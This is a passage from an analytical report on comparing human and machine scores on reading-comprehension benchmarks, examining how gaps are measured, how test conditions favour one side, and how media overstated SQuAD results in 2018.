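Either figure left plenty of headroom in 2024, and people's near-perfect agreement suggests that few claims were faulty. The models did worst on claims that required evidence from across the book, getting 41.6% of those pairs right on average, compared with 59.8% of pairs that needed evidence from only one or two sentences.

By February 2025, the best score had risen to 67.4%, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025, *CLIPPER*). That left a gap of 27 to 30 points on pairs. No later score for the full benchmark is available to show how much of the gap remains, but o3's 100% on the other fiction test suggests that 67.4% is out of date.

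PRELUDE's gap of 16.6 points is harder to interpret. Its F1 is calculated over the labels "consistent" and "contradict", not over shared words. The human score of 81.7 comes from only part of the 795 items. Annotators sometimes disagreed because they understood a character differently, so the ceiling may be well below 100. The headroom is about 16.6 points if the ceiling is close to 81.7, and about twice that if it is near 100.

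Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1 without receiving any text from the books, using only what it had retained from training. When Yu and colleagues gave it 40 retrieved excerpts, its score fell to 60.7. The best score by any model with excerpts was GPT-4o's 62.9. The gap between 65.1 and the human score is therefore a gap between people who knew the books well and a model that had no text, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would do if given the whole book.

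### Could the models have seen the questions before?

If a model's training data included the test questions, its score may reflect memorised answers, and the remaining headroom is larger than it looks. Stanford guards against this by keeping the SQuAD test set secret and running each submitted system itself. The 2021 score of 93.2 is therefore unlikely to come from memorised test answers.

The cleaned samples don't have this protection. Vendrow and colleagues used test questions when the test answers were public and validation questions otherwise, and both had been online for years before developers trained the models. The perfect score on DROP could partly reflect training on these questions.

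There is some evidence against large-scale memorisation, at least for SQuAD 2.0. A model that had memorised the answer key would reproduce the gold answers even to faulty questions, but the average model missed about half of the 90 questions that Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected. It is therefore unlikely that most models had memorised the whole key, though they could still have memorised some of the answers.

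Karpinska and colleagues designed NoCha to limit training-data contamination by using mostly novels from 2023 and 2024 and withholding the claims about them. They published only a sample based on classic books. This protects less against newer models, which may have trained on the novels or on reviews and summaries of them. Yu and colleagues made this point in August 2025 and described the public sample as "largely conquered" by language models. That result doesn't show that models do as well on the withheld claims, because they have had far more opportunity to learn about the classics.

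Having seen a book in training doesn't necessarily help a model judge detailed claims about it. Pham and colleagues built a similar test from public-domain books and found that likely exposure to the texts made no difference to their baseline models' performance. Those models were fairly small, though, and a larger one may have memorized more. Researchers could check this on NoCha by adding claims about novels published after a model's training ended and comparing its accuracy on those novels and the older ones.

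## Do large gaps between people and machines lead researchers to neglected datasets?

A large gap between human and machine scores can draw attention to a little-used dataset, but there is little evidence that researchers choose datasets this way. The gap is also easy to get wrong. Of the four examples Dzendzik and colleagues gave in 2021, only one is roughly right as listed.

### The argument and its four examples

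If people can answer a dataset's questions and machines can't, the dataset presumably contains unsolved research problems. Researchers may overlook it because they tend to work on popular datasets with busy leaderboards. A list of datasets with large gaps could redirect their effort, and one of the survey's stated aims was to draw attention to less popular datasets. Declerck and colleagues made a similar appeal in 2023. One of their examples was MathQA, a set of mathematical questions in ordinary language, on which people scored 87% and the best system scored 54.2%.

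The table shows the four examples, which Dzendzik and colleagues last checked in September 2021. The last column gives the gap at that time, corrected for the problems described below.

| Dataset | Best machine | People | Gap as listed | Gap after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliCR (medical case reports) | 33.9 | 53.7 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| RecipeQA (illustrated recipes) | 29.07 | 73.63 | 44.6 | about 26 |
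| ShARC (rules and regulations) | 81.2 | 93.9 | 12.7 | unknown |
| HotpotQA (facts from two paragraphs) | 83.61 | 96.37 | 12.8 | 7.8 |

For CliCR, the human and machine scores are both F1, but the medical expert answered 100 validation questions and the machine answered the test set. The other three pairs of scores have more serious problems.

### HotpotQA: an upper bound against a single system

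For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowdworkers were asked to write questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs and to mark the sentences that support the answer. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and five sentences support it.

The researchers score the answer alone and also the answer with its supporting sentences. For the joint score, they multiply the precision of the answer by the precision of the chosen sentences, do the same for recall, and take the harmonic mean of the two products. A reader who correctly answers "Malfunkshun" but marks only four of the five supporting sentences has a joint precision of 1 and a joint recall of 0.8. The joint F1 is then 0.89, although the F1 for the answer alone is 1.

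Yang and colleagues also calculated human performance in two ways, using 1,000 questions. First they compared the question writer's answer with those of at least three other workers and kept the best match. Then they calculated an upper bound by comparing every worker's answer with all the others and keeping the highest score on each question. Under the second method, a question gets full marks if any two workers agree. Suppose four workers each choose at random between two equally good answers. At least two will always agree, so the upper bound is 100%, but any one worker will match at least one of the other three only 87.5% of the time.

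| | One worker | Upper bound | Best system, May 2021 | Best system, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, F1 | 91.40 | 98.77 | 83.61 | 85.04 |
| Answer and sentences, F1 | 82.55 | 96.37 | 75.72 | 77.54 |
| Answer and sentences, exact match | 52.30 | 84.60 | 48.15 | 50.53 |

The survey's 96.37 is therefore the upper bound for the joint task, while its 83.61 is a machine's score for the answer alone. When the same measures are compared, the machine scored 7.8 points below one worker on answers and 6.8 points below on the joint task. It scored 15.2 and 20.7 points below the upper bound, respectively.

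Even the 7.8-point gap may overstate the difference in reading ability. The question writers worked from the two relevant paragraphs, whereas the machine received those two mixed with eight others. When Yang and colleagues removed the extra paragraphs, their 2018 model gained 5.3 points. Later systems were better at finding the right paragraphs, so they would probably gain less from this change.

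Yang and colleagues had also selected test questions that were hard for machines. They set aside the 60% of multi-paragraph questions that their models answered correctly and with high confidence, and drew the test sets from the rest. This makes the gap between people and machines larger than it would be on ordinary questions of the same kind.

### ShARC: people did only part of the task

In ShARC, a user asks a question about a government rule, such as whether someone working in Canada must keep paying UK National Insurance. The system can answer yes or no, reply that the rule is irrelevant, or ask a follow-up question, for example whether the person has been abroad for 52 weeks or less. It may also have to interpret a short description of the user's situation.

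In *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) had three workers respond to each of 200 rule texts. The human score of 93.9% covers only the workers' choice between yes, no and a follow-up question. To calculate it, they compared the second worker's choice with the majority vote, which apparently included that worker's own vote.

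This method favors people, because a worker's answer counts as wrong only when it is outvoted. All three workers agreed on 72.3% of the items. Even if two of the three agreed on every other item, two workers chosen at random would agree only about 82% of the time (72.3 + 27.7 ÷ 3). Another agreement statistic in the paper suggests a figure nearer 88%, but both figures are well below 93.9%.

Dzendzik and colleagues list the machine's 81.2 without naming the system or the measure. If it comes from the full task, the machine's task was harder than the people's. The creators' best system chose the right type of response 80.8% of the time when there was no description of the user's situation, but a combined system scored 61.9% on the full task.

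Saeidi and colleagues also ran a small user study. People who read the rules and worked out the answer themselves were right 68% of the time, while those who only answered follow-up questions from an idealized assistant reached the right conclusion 93% of the time. The 68% isn't directly comparable with 81.2 either, because the tasks differ, but the study shows that people find it harder to apply these rules without help than 93.9% suggests.

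### RecipeQA: an old score from a weak system

Yagcioglu, Erdem and colleagues (2018) automatically generated the 36,786 questions in *RecipeQA* from about 20,000 recipes with photographs. Three of the dataset's four tasks require choosing or ordering pictures. In the fourth, the reader picks a missing step title from four options.

Both scores in the survey seem to belong to the missing-title task. The survey gives RecipeQA's size as 9,800 questions, which matches the 9,761 questions of this type. Wizwand's *RecipeQA*, a page of collected results, also lists 73.6 for this task. But the original paper reports no human score, so it is unclear who was tested or how many questions they answered.

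The machine's score of 29.07% came from the creators' first attempt, a model whose settings they had not tuned, and random guessing would have scored 25%. On a task of finding the picture that doesn't belong, the same kind of model scored 28.1%, while a simple rule that picked the picture least like the others scored 65.8%. The 44.6-point gap therefore reflected the model's weakness as much as the dataset's difficulty.

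It was also out of date. *Latent Alignment of Procedural Concepts in Multimodal Recipes* (Rajaby Faghihi, Mirzaee and colleagues, 2021) presented a new system for the missing-title task in January 2021, eight months before the survey's last check. HyperAI's *Question Answering On Recipeqa* lists the system at 47.5%, which narrows the gap to about 26 points.

### What happened to the four datasets

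HotpotQA has received plenty of attention. The leaderboard for the ten-paragraph version on the HotpotQA website has 79 entries, some of them from the same teams, and 67 date from before October 2021. The best system of August 2023 trailed one worker by 6.4 points on answers and 5.0 on the joint task. On joint exact match it was 1.8 points behind, which is less than the human score's margin of error of about 3 points.

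Researchers still use the dataset, but their results don't always update this comparison. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, tests its method on 500 of the 7,405 development questions instead of the official test set. The leaderboard scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

ShARC also attracted several groups. *E3* (Zhong and Zettlemoyer, 2019) reported a new best result with a system that extracts the conditions from a rule and checks which ones the conversation has already settled. *Unsupervised Technique To Conversational Machine Reading* (2021) replaced the short rule texts with the full text of the web pages they came from, which makes its results harder to compare with others. By the time of *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025), researchers had tried many techniques on ShARC and were testing prompted language models. It is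 unclear how far they have moved beyond 81.2 on the same measure.

A few groups worked on RecipeQA. Wizwand also lists a score of 77.6 on a RecipeQA gap-filling task under a separate heading. That is higher than the human score of 73.6, but the questions may differ, so it is weak evidence that a machine has outperformed people. Researchers interested in step-by-step instructions have since built new datasets. *ProMQA* (2024) introduced one on which people again did reasonably well and leading models struggled.

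CliCR has the least evidence available. In September 2021, the best machine score Dzendzik and colleagues listed was still the one Šuster and Daelemans published with the dataset in 2018. It is unclear whether anyone has since closed the gap.

There is little evidence that the gaps attracted researchers. *Procedural Reasoning Networks for Understanding Multimodal Procedures* (2019) mentions the remaining distance to human performance on RecipeQA, but three of the dataset's creators co-wrote the paper, which appeared two years before the survey. Zhong and Zettlemoyer give a practical reason for working on ShARC, to help people find out whether they qualify for government benefits. Only 12 of the 79 entries on HotpotQA date from after September 2021, so the survey did not visibly increase activity there.

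### Why a gap can persist

The simplest explanation for a lasting gap is that few people have tried to close it. On RecipeQA, one serious attempt seems to have narrowed the 44.6-point gap by about 18 points. A gap that remains after 79 attempts is better evidence of a hard problem than one that remains after three, though the human score may also be out of reach for other reasons.

A strict measure can also widen the gap, but only if it lowers machines' scores more than people's. Šuster and Daelemans scored CliCR answers in several ways, so we can check this. The table uses the best machine on each measure and puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

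| Measure | Best machine | Medical expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 33.9 | 53.7 | 19.8 |
| Exact match | 24.5 | 35 | 10.5 |
| Shared sequences of up to four words | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| Similarity of meaning | 51 | 67 | 16 |

The size of the gap depends on the measure. The last row is the most useful for this question because it uses a computer's estimate of how close two answers are in meaning, even if they share no words. Starting from the score of a randomly chosen medical term, the best machine had covered 64% of the distance to the expert on this measure, compared with 59% on F1. The difference should be larger if strict wording were the main problem.

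A restriction on the systems' answers probably mattered more. In the experiments, the systems could only choose among medical terms in the case report, and the gold answer appeared there word for word in only 59% of cases. The best exact-match score was far below 59%, so the restriction can't explain all the errors. But a system that can write its own answers would have a higher maximum score, and some of the gap may have disappeared when such systems became common.

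Restricted access to data can also keep a gap open. According to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, researchers have to email the author to obtain CliCR. This is a small obstacle, but many other datasets can be downloaded directly. RecipeQA has a private test set, and submissions are scored through its website. This protects the answers from leaking into training data, but new official scores depend on the website continuing to work.

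Some tasks require more than reading. RecipeQA includes photographs, so a text-only system lacks part of the input. CliCR requires medical knowledge, although that seems to be only part of its difficulty. A team that studies reading might spend months on such a dataset and mostly improve its system's handling of pictures or medical terms, which could be worthwhile but wasn't the team's goal.

A model can also narrow the gap without reading any better. *Towards Solving Multimodal Comprehension* (2021) reports that on RecipeQA, a model that saw only the answer options performed nearly as well as the dataset creators' original neural model. The first and last steps of recipes often have titles containing "Ingredients" or "Enjoy", so a model can learn to favor those words. The RecipeQA paper, *A Dataset for Multimodal Comprehension of Cooking Recipes*, had presented the mixture of text and pictures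 as a safeguard against superficial clues. *Challenges in Procedural Multimodal Machine Comprehension* (2021) later proposed a new way to benchmark the task.

### When a weak human score makes a dataset look finished

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and leave a dataset too early. Once a machine passes a weak human baseline, they consider the dataset solved and it drops off any list of large gaps, however much headroom is left.

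RACE, a collection of English exams from Chinese schools, shows how much a dataset's label as solved or unsolved depends on which human score is used. Declerck and colleagues found the human baseline in 21st place on its leaderboard, almost 20 points behind the best system. Dzendzik and colleagues marked the same dataset as unsolved, presumably because they compared machines with the 94.5% ceiling instead of the crowdworkers' 73.3%. If researchers had gone by the crowdworkers' score, they would have stopped paying attention to RACE years earlier.

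The survey labels the Children's Book Test as solved, based on a human score of 82, although the experiment by Bajgar and colleagues had already suggested about 13 points of headroom on its common-noun questions. Someone using the survey to choose a dataset would have skipped the test.

It is harder to establish whether the "solved" label itself drives researchers away. The SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard has only six entries dated after 2021, but the leaderboard for HotpotQA, which the survey lists as unsolved, has only nine. Interest in both fell at about the same time, so the label can't be the whole explanation. Researchers may have moved on to larger models and newer tests.

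### Datasets without a human score

Datasets can be ranked by their gaps only if someone has measured human performance on them. The survey's table has no human score for WikiReading, its largest dataset (18.9 million questions), or for widely used ones such as MS MARCO and ARC. A list of large gaps would therefore omit these datasets, even though they may contain plenty of unsolved problems.

Tests that are hard by design can also lack a human score. On Dynabench, a platform where people write new questions to exploit the weaknesses of current models, Declerck and colleagues found that most tasks had no human score in 2023. A missing score should therefore count as an unknown gap, not a gap of zero.

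### Deciding whether a gap is worth pursuing

Most of the problems above are cheap to detect before starting a project. A researcher could work through these steps in order and stop when the gap disappears:

1. Find both scores in their original sources. Check that they use the same measure, similar questions and the same input, and recalculate the gap if they don't.
2. Find out whether the human score comes from one person, a vote or an upper bound. Look for an estimate of the ceiling as well.
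3. Run a current model on the public questions. An old leaderboard score may only show that people stopped submitting systems.
4. Run the same model without the passage, to see how much of its score depends on reading.
5. Give careful readers about 50 of the questions that the model gets wrong, without showing them the gold answers, and mark both sets of answers by meaning. The margin of error is up to 14 points, which is enough to tell whether readers can solve most of these questions or only a few.
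6. If they can solve most of them, look at what the questions require. The gap is worth pursuing if the missing skill is one the researcher wants to study, and if other groups can get the data and check the result.

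## Which differences in test conditions make the comparison misleading?

People and machines rarely take a reading test under the same conditions, so part of the gap between their scores may not reflect reading ability. On older benchmarks, most of the differences favored machines, which had trained on thousands of similar questions, while people got a few examples and little time. On newer benchmarks, the differences can favor either side.

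| Condition | Typical difference | Usually favors |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the task | People see a few dozen examples at most, while a machine may train on hundreds of thousands | Machines |
| Instructions | People rely on written guidelines, while a trained machine infers the rules from gold answers | Machines, if the guidelines are unclear |
| Pay and motivation | People may earn little, or earn the same for a wrong answer | Machines |
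| Time | People have seconds or minutes, sometimes for a text that takes hours to read | Machines |
| Text shown | People may get only the relevant excerpts, or a machine may get a shortened text | Either |
| Familiarity with the test's style | A trained machine knows what the gold answers look like, and most crowdworkers don't | Machines, unless the human readers know the test well |

In their 2023 review of SuperGLUE and SQuAD, Declerck and colleagues argued that the setup favored machines over people. By then the best systems outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks they listed, and the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on the overall leaderboard. People had answered only small samples of the test questions, researchers had combined their answers in different ways, and many papers didn't report who the annotators were or what training they received. Machines could also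 learn accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions, which someone who has seen 30 examples has no chance to learn.

They found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but added that without results from a fair test, nobody could claim that people were still better either. If unfair conditions contributed to a machine's lead, fair ones might reverse that lead or only shrink it. To find out, researchers have to change one condition and measure again.

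### Training on the task

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, which has nine tasks on single sentences and pairs of sentences. For each task, crowdworkers read brief instructions and worked through 20 practice examples whose gold answers they could check. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 test questions, and their majority answer was scored. BERT was trained on the full training set for each task, which ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples.

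People averaged 87.1 and BERT 80.5, even though people had far less practice. BERT scored higher on three of the nine tasks, with its largest lead on Quora Question Pairs, which tests whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT trained on 364,000 of these pairs and scored 72.1 F1, compared with 59.5 for people. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write concise instructions that matched the gold answers, so BERT's lead may only reflect its greater exposure to how the dataset's makers labeled such pairs.

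They made two further comparisons to find out how much these conditions mattered:

| | People | BERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| Only questions on which all five workers agreed | 93.7 | 83.5 | 10.2 |
| BERT trained on at most 500 examples per task | 87.1 | 68.5 | 18.6 |

The second row separates the effect of unclear guidelines from that of hard questions. Workers may disagree because the guidelines don't cover a case or because the question is hard, and keeping only the unanimous questions removes both kinds of question. BERT learned the rules from gold answers, so unclear guidelines should not affect it, and its score should rise only because the hard questions are gone. BERT gained 3.0 points and people gained 6.6. The 3.6-point difference is a rough estimate of how much unclear guidelines lowered human scores. On the Quora task, BERT's lead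 over people shrank from 12.6 F1 points to 3.9.

This estimate is probably too high, because selecting questions by human agreement favors people. It removes every question on which the workers disagreed, where at least some of them must have been wrong, but it doesn't similarly filter out BERT's mistakes.

The third row isolates the effect of the amount of training, since the model and the questions stay the same. BERT lost 12 points, and the gap nearly tripled. On the Quora task, BERT still narrowly beat people after training on 5,000 examples (61.0 F1) but fell behind them with 1,000 (55.8 F1). Even 500 examples is 25 times as many as the workers saw. But the workers had been using English all their lives, so it is hard to say how many examples would make the comparison fair.

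Two GLUE tasks, MultiNLI and RTE, provide another check, because both require judging whether one text implies another. MultiNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE has 2,500. People scored about 92% on MultiNLI and 94% on RTE, whereas BERT scored about 86% and 70%. RTE's smaller training set is the most obvious explanation for BERT's 16-point drop. A later version of BERT, BigBird, was trained on all the sentence-pair tasks together and scored 85.1% on RTE.

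The average also depends heavily on WNLI, the task with the fewest training examples, which tests common-sense reasoning about sentences. People scored 95.9% on it, while BERT scored 65.1%, no better than always giving the most frequent answer. Without WNLI, people would have led BERT by only 3.5 points, and BigBird would have beaten people by 0.3 points.

### Models that answer from instructions alone

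The imbalance in training changed once language models could answer from instructions alone, without training on the benchmark's own examples. Declerck and colleagues cite early 2023 results for ChatGPT tested this way. It scored 86.8% on BoolQ, compared with 89.0% for people, and 85.2% on RTE, compared with 93.6% for people. On COPA, a task about cause and effect, it scored 58.0%, compared with 100% for people.

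Declerck and colleagues set these results aside because ChatGPT scored so far below people and specialized systems. But the comparison between people and ChatGPT was the more even one in terms of training. If anything, it favored people, who had practiced on 20 or 30 questions with the answers available. However, ChatGPT had learned from an enormous amount of text, which may have included some of the test questions. Outsiders could at least see the earlier imbalance from the size of the training set, but they usually can't tell how much practice a model like ChatGPT has had.

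The ChatGPT scores are now dated, since the best models of 2026 are much stronger. Researchers still train models on individual benchmarks. *LongBench v2*, a 2024 test on very long texts, has no training set, but *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trained models on its shorter items and tested them on its longer ones. That is a sensible way to compare training methods, but the scores aren't comparable to a human baseline from people who had no such practice.

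### Instructions

Vague instructions can lower a human score even when readers understand the text. In SuperGLUE's WiC task, readers judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one item, a senator receives severe criticism from his opponent and a politician receives a lot of public criticism. The gold answer is that "criticism" has different meanings in the two sentences, which few readers would guess. The annotators who provided the human baseline were not dictionary experts and did not see a list of the possible senses.

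A machine that trains on thousands of such items can learn from the gold answers where the cutoff lies. Even so, the best system Declerck and colleagues list scored 77.7%, while people scored 80.0%. The poor instructions probably made the human lead look smaller than it was.

Instructions can also raise a human score. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) points out that two crowdworkers who follow the same guidelines may agree more than two people who read for their own purposes. It therefore measures human agreement using passages that readers highlighted without being told what mattered. Highlighting has no gold answer, but the argument also applies to SQuAD, where the human baseline measures how well one worker's answer matches the others'. When all the workers follow the instruction to select the shortest possible answer, the score rises without any improvement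 in their reading.

### Pay and motivation

Hourly pay for the workers who set the human baselines varied more than sixfold. According to Declerck and colleagues, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, which asks readers to fill gaps in news summaries. They earned $9 on SQuAD 1.1, $10.50 on SQuAD 2.0 and $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's creators measured themselves. The rate for MultiRC is unknown.

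Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may be one reason people trailed the best system on ReCoRD, 91.7 to 96.4. They also suggest that pay might explain what they call the 18.2% human error rate on MultiRC, although that figure is 100 minus an F1 score, not the share of wrong answers. Both explanations are plausible but untested. Across tasks, higher pay didn't always go with higher scores. Workers paid $3.60 an hour scored 91.7 F1 on ReCoRD, while workers paid $23.75 an hour answered 89.0% of the BoolQ questions correctly. The tasks are too different for this to show that pay doesn't matter. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to offer different rates for the same questions.

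How people are paid may matter as much as how much they are paid. In an experiment by Zou and colleagues, readers rushed when slower reading cost them money. Berzak and colleagues paid online workers a bonus for correct answers, but the workers still did not perform as well as supervised students.

### Time

Some time limits give people a different task from the model's. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) describes comparing people and models "on the exact same task". People saw the sentence one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and then had 5 seconds to answer a question about it. If they ran out of time, the researchers counted the answer as wrong. A language model has the whole sentence available while it answers. The time pressure makes sense in a study of how people process difficult sentences, but the resulting human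 score partly measures memory and speed.

The effect of a time limit is harder to judge on long texts, where some limit is unavoidable. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions about documents such as novels, financial reports and code. The median text is 54,000 words long, and the longest run to about 2 million. The human readers were 24 experts chosen for their subject and year of study. They could search the files and answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes.

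The experts got 53.7% right. The best model that answered directly, GPT-4o, got 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, got 57.7%. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives the human score as 50.1%.) At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 3,600 words in 15 minutes, or 7% of the median text. The experts therefore had to search for the answer, and their score measures how well people can quickly find and use information in a document they haven't read.

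Several other conditions affected the 4-point difference between o1-preview and the experts:

- The experts answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions. If they had guessed at random among the four options, their score would have risen by about 2 points.
- The researchers sent a question back for revision if an expert answered it correctly within three minutes. This happened to about 7% of submissions. If those questions had stayed in the test unchanged, the experts would have scored roughly 57%.
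- The researchers also sent back questions that three weaker models all answered correctly, which lowered the machines' scores.
- Some texts were too long for the models, so the researchers cut out the middle. The experts had the complete files.

Even without these complications, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so o1-preview could be either better or worse than the experts.

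The 15-minute limit also only partly explains the low human score. In each of the six task categories, the experts' median time was under nine minutes, so most answers came well before the limit. On 50 questions about sets of academic papers and textbooks, they took a median of 6.1 minutes and got 22% right, slightly less than expected from random guessing. They were paid 25 yuan (about $3.50) for each question they reviewed, whether or not they answered it correctly, so they had little financial reason to keep reading, and a longer limit alone might not have helped much.

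Bai and colleagues also divide the questions into easy and hard, partly by whether an expert solved each one within ten minutes. On the hard questions, o1-preview scored 52.1% and people scored 25.1%, but people did badly largely because their failures had put questions in that group. Only the scores on the full set are worth comparing.

Models have since clearly passed the experts' score. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean language model, gives results for several models on all 503 questions without training on the benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 64.6%, nearly 11 points above the experts, a lead too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the model outperforms people who have about 15 minutes, but it doesn't show how the model compares with someone who has read the document.

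The same report shows how easily humans and models can end up being scored on different questions. Its main comparison excludes 87 supposedly English items that contained Chinese characters, and removing them changed the ranking of the models. No human score is available for the remaining 416 questions, so the human score of 53.7% applies only to the full set.

Machines can now also search the files, as the experts did. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), two systems built on GPT-5.4 answered 200 of the questions with the documents stored on disk. One had a limit of five minutes per question and never exceeded it, but five minutes is a severe restriction for a person working with a text of this length. Giving people and machines the same time limit would therefore not make the test fair.

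### The text each side sees

Giving people and machines the same pages is the cleanest way to remove differences in the text, and Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026), in *RECON*, did this for part of their benchmark. They used a computer program to generate 24 fictional case files on crimes, medical histories and financial investigations, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Many questions require the reader to follow the consequences of a change, such as which conclusions no longer hold and which still have other support if a piece of evidence turns out to be contaminated.

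Moharir and colleagues could not expect people to read a whole file for each question, so they prepared packets of about 12 entries, including those needed for the answer and some misleading ones. Three student volunteers answered each of 60 questions from these packets, and the majority answer counted. The researchers then gave two language models the same packets and questions.

| | Correct on the 60 questions, from the packet | Accuracy on 1,414 questions, from the full file |
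|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 38 (63.3%) | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 28 (46.7%) | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 (41.7%) | 15.3% |

People scored 63.3% and GPT-5.1 scored 20.3%, but people read a dozen excerpts while GPT-5.1 read an entire file. In the matched test, where both read the same text, the gap fell from 43 points to 16.7. Most of the apparent human advantage therefore came from reading excerpts. That share is approximate because the 60 questions include ten of each type, and the full set has a different mix.

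Sixty questions is a small number for measuring a gap, because both scores are uncertain. If the two sides had answered separate random samples of n questions and got shares p₁ and p₂ right, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

The 95% margin of error for the gap between the students and GPT-5.1 is 1.96 × √(0.633 × 0.367/60 + 0.467 × 0.533/60) = 0.176, or 17.6 points. The true gap could plausibly be from about −1 to 34 points, so the model might be level with the students. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range is 4 to 39 points.

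Because both sides answered the same questions, a more precise test is possible. It uses only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong. People got ten more right than GPT-5.1, but that could happen in different ways:

- If people solved everything that GPT-5.1 solved plus ten more, the disagreements are split 10 to 0. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 tries.
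- If people alone solved 20 questions and GPT-5.1 alone solved 10, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

Moharir and colleagues do not report how the disagreements were split, so the strength of their evidence is unclear. With 300 questions instead of 60, even the cruder formula would give a margin of error of about 8 points, and a gap this large would be convincing.

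Other differences remain even when the packets are identical. The human score comes from a vote, which tends to score higher than the individual voters, while each model answered alone. The students were unpaid, but they spent about eight and a half minutes on each question, so lack of pay does not seem to have made them careless. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results may not hold for them.

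### Familiarity with the test and with the kind of text

Someone who has never seen SQuAD doesn't know how much detail its gold answers include. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) removed this disadvantage before taking the test themselves. Each participating researcher answered 500 practice questions and compared the answers with the gold ones. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set and scored 95.1 F1, level with XLNet, the best model in the study. Crowdworkers had scored 91.2 on the test set.

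Practice probably accounts for much of the 4-point improvement, but the readers were also graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with a professional interest in the result. As in the GLUE experiment, people may have been able to read the text from the start and only needed to learn what the test required.

Miller and colleagues also tested what happens when the text changes. They built four new test sets, following the original SQuAD procedure as closely as they could and giving crowdworkers the same instructions and interface. One set used new Wikipedia articles and the others used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They ran over 100 models trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia passages, and they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

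| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models (F1 points) | Drop for people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | about 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Models did about as well on new Wikipedia questions as on the original ones, so they had not just adapted to one set of test questions. People scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions, even though the kind of text was the same. Their drops of about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon may therefore come mostly from small differences in how the new gold answers were collected, and hardly at all from the unfamiliar text.

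The models' scores, by contrast, depended heavily on the source of the text. XLNet matched the researchers on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 F1 and they scored 92.1. Miller and colleagues found that differences in answer types and required reasoning explained little of the drop. The high human scores also rule out faulty questions as the explanation.

Models trained on SQuAD learned from the same kind of Wikipedia paragraphs that the original test used. That is fair if the claim is only that a machine can answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but it favors the machine if the claim is that it can read. Models with broader training can do better on other kinds of text. One trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD-only model on passages from Reddit and Amazon, though it still trailed people. Current language models learn from far more varied text, so their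 scores would presumably drop much less.

### The reports of January 2018

On 15 January 2018, Fortune ran a Bloomberg report under the title *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do*. It said that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had outscored people on SQuAD, 82.44 to 82.304. Microsoft had reached 82.650 on the same test. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, the company's chief scientist for language processing called Alibaba's result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

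The scores were real, but the models' leads over the human score were small. The test set has 9,533 questions. Fortune reported that the model had answered more than 100,000, which is the size of the whole dataset. Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points amounts to 13 test questions, and Microsoft's to 33. Both leads are smaller than the human score's margin of error, which is at least 0.8 points, or about 76 questions.

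Alibaba's system also outscored people only on exact match, the measure the reports used. On F1, people scored 91.2 and the system scored 88.6. F1 is the better guide to who had found the right information, because much of the human loss on exact match came from disagreements about where an answer begins and ends.

Nearly every condition discussed here also favored the machines. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) notes that the crowdworkers had about 24 seconds and earned about 6 cents for each answer. They had no practice with feedback, while the machines had trained on tens of thousands of SQuAD questions. It also quotes the researcher Yoav Goldberg as explaining that SQuAD's creators measured human performance to check the quality of the dataset, not to find out how well people read. In one of Full Fact's examples, a worker lost marks for giving the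 home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" when two others had chosen "Scottish Parliament building".

Results from Miller and colleagues suggest how the 2018 systems would have done on a broader test. One model scored 85.9 F1 on SQuAD and 69.2 on Amazon reviews, and another scored 92.7 and 80.8. On that trend, a system with Alibaba's SQuAD score of 88.6 would score about 74 on the reviews, 18 points below the researchers' 92.1.

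The headlines were therefore wrong about reading in general and premature about SQuAD. Soon afterwards, XLNet matched practiced readers on SQuAD's Wikipedia passages.

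## How should a human baseline be collected and reported, and when is it better to have none?

A human baseline is worth collecting when researchers want to compare machines with people and can test enough suitable readers under conditions close to the machines'. If they only want to rank machines, or can recruit only one or two hurried readers, it may be better to omit the baseline and show another way that people can answer the questions.

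### How often researchers report one

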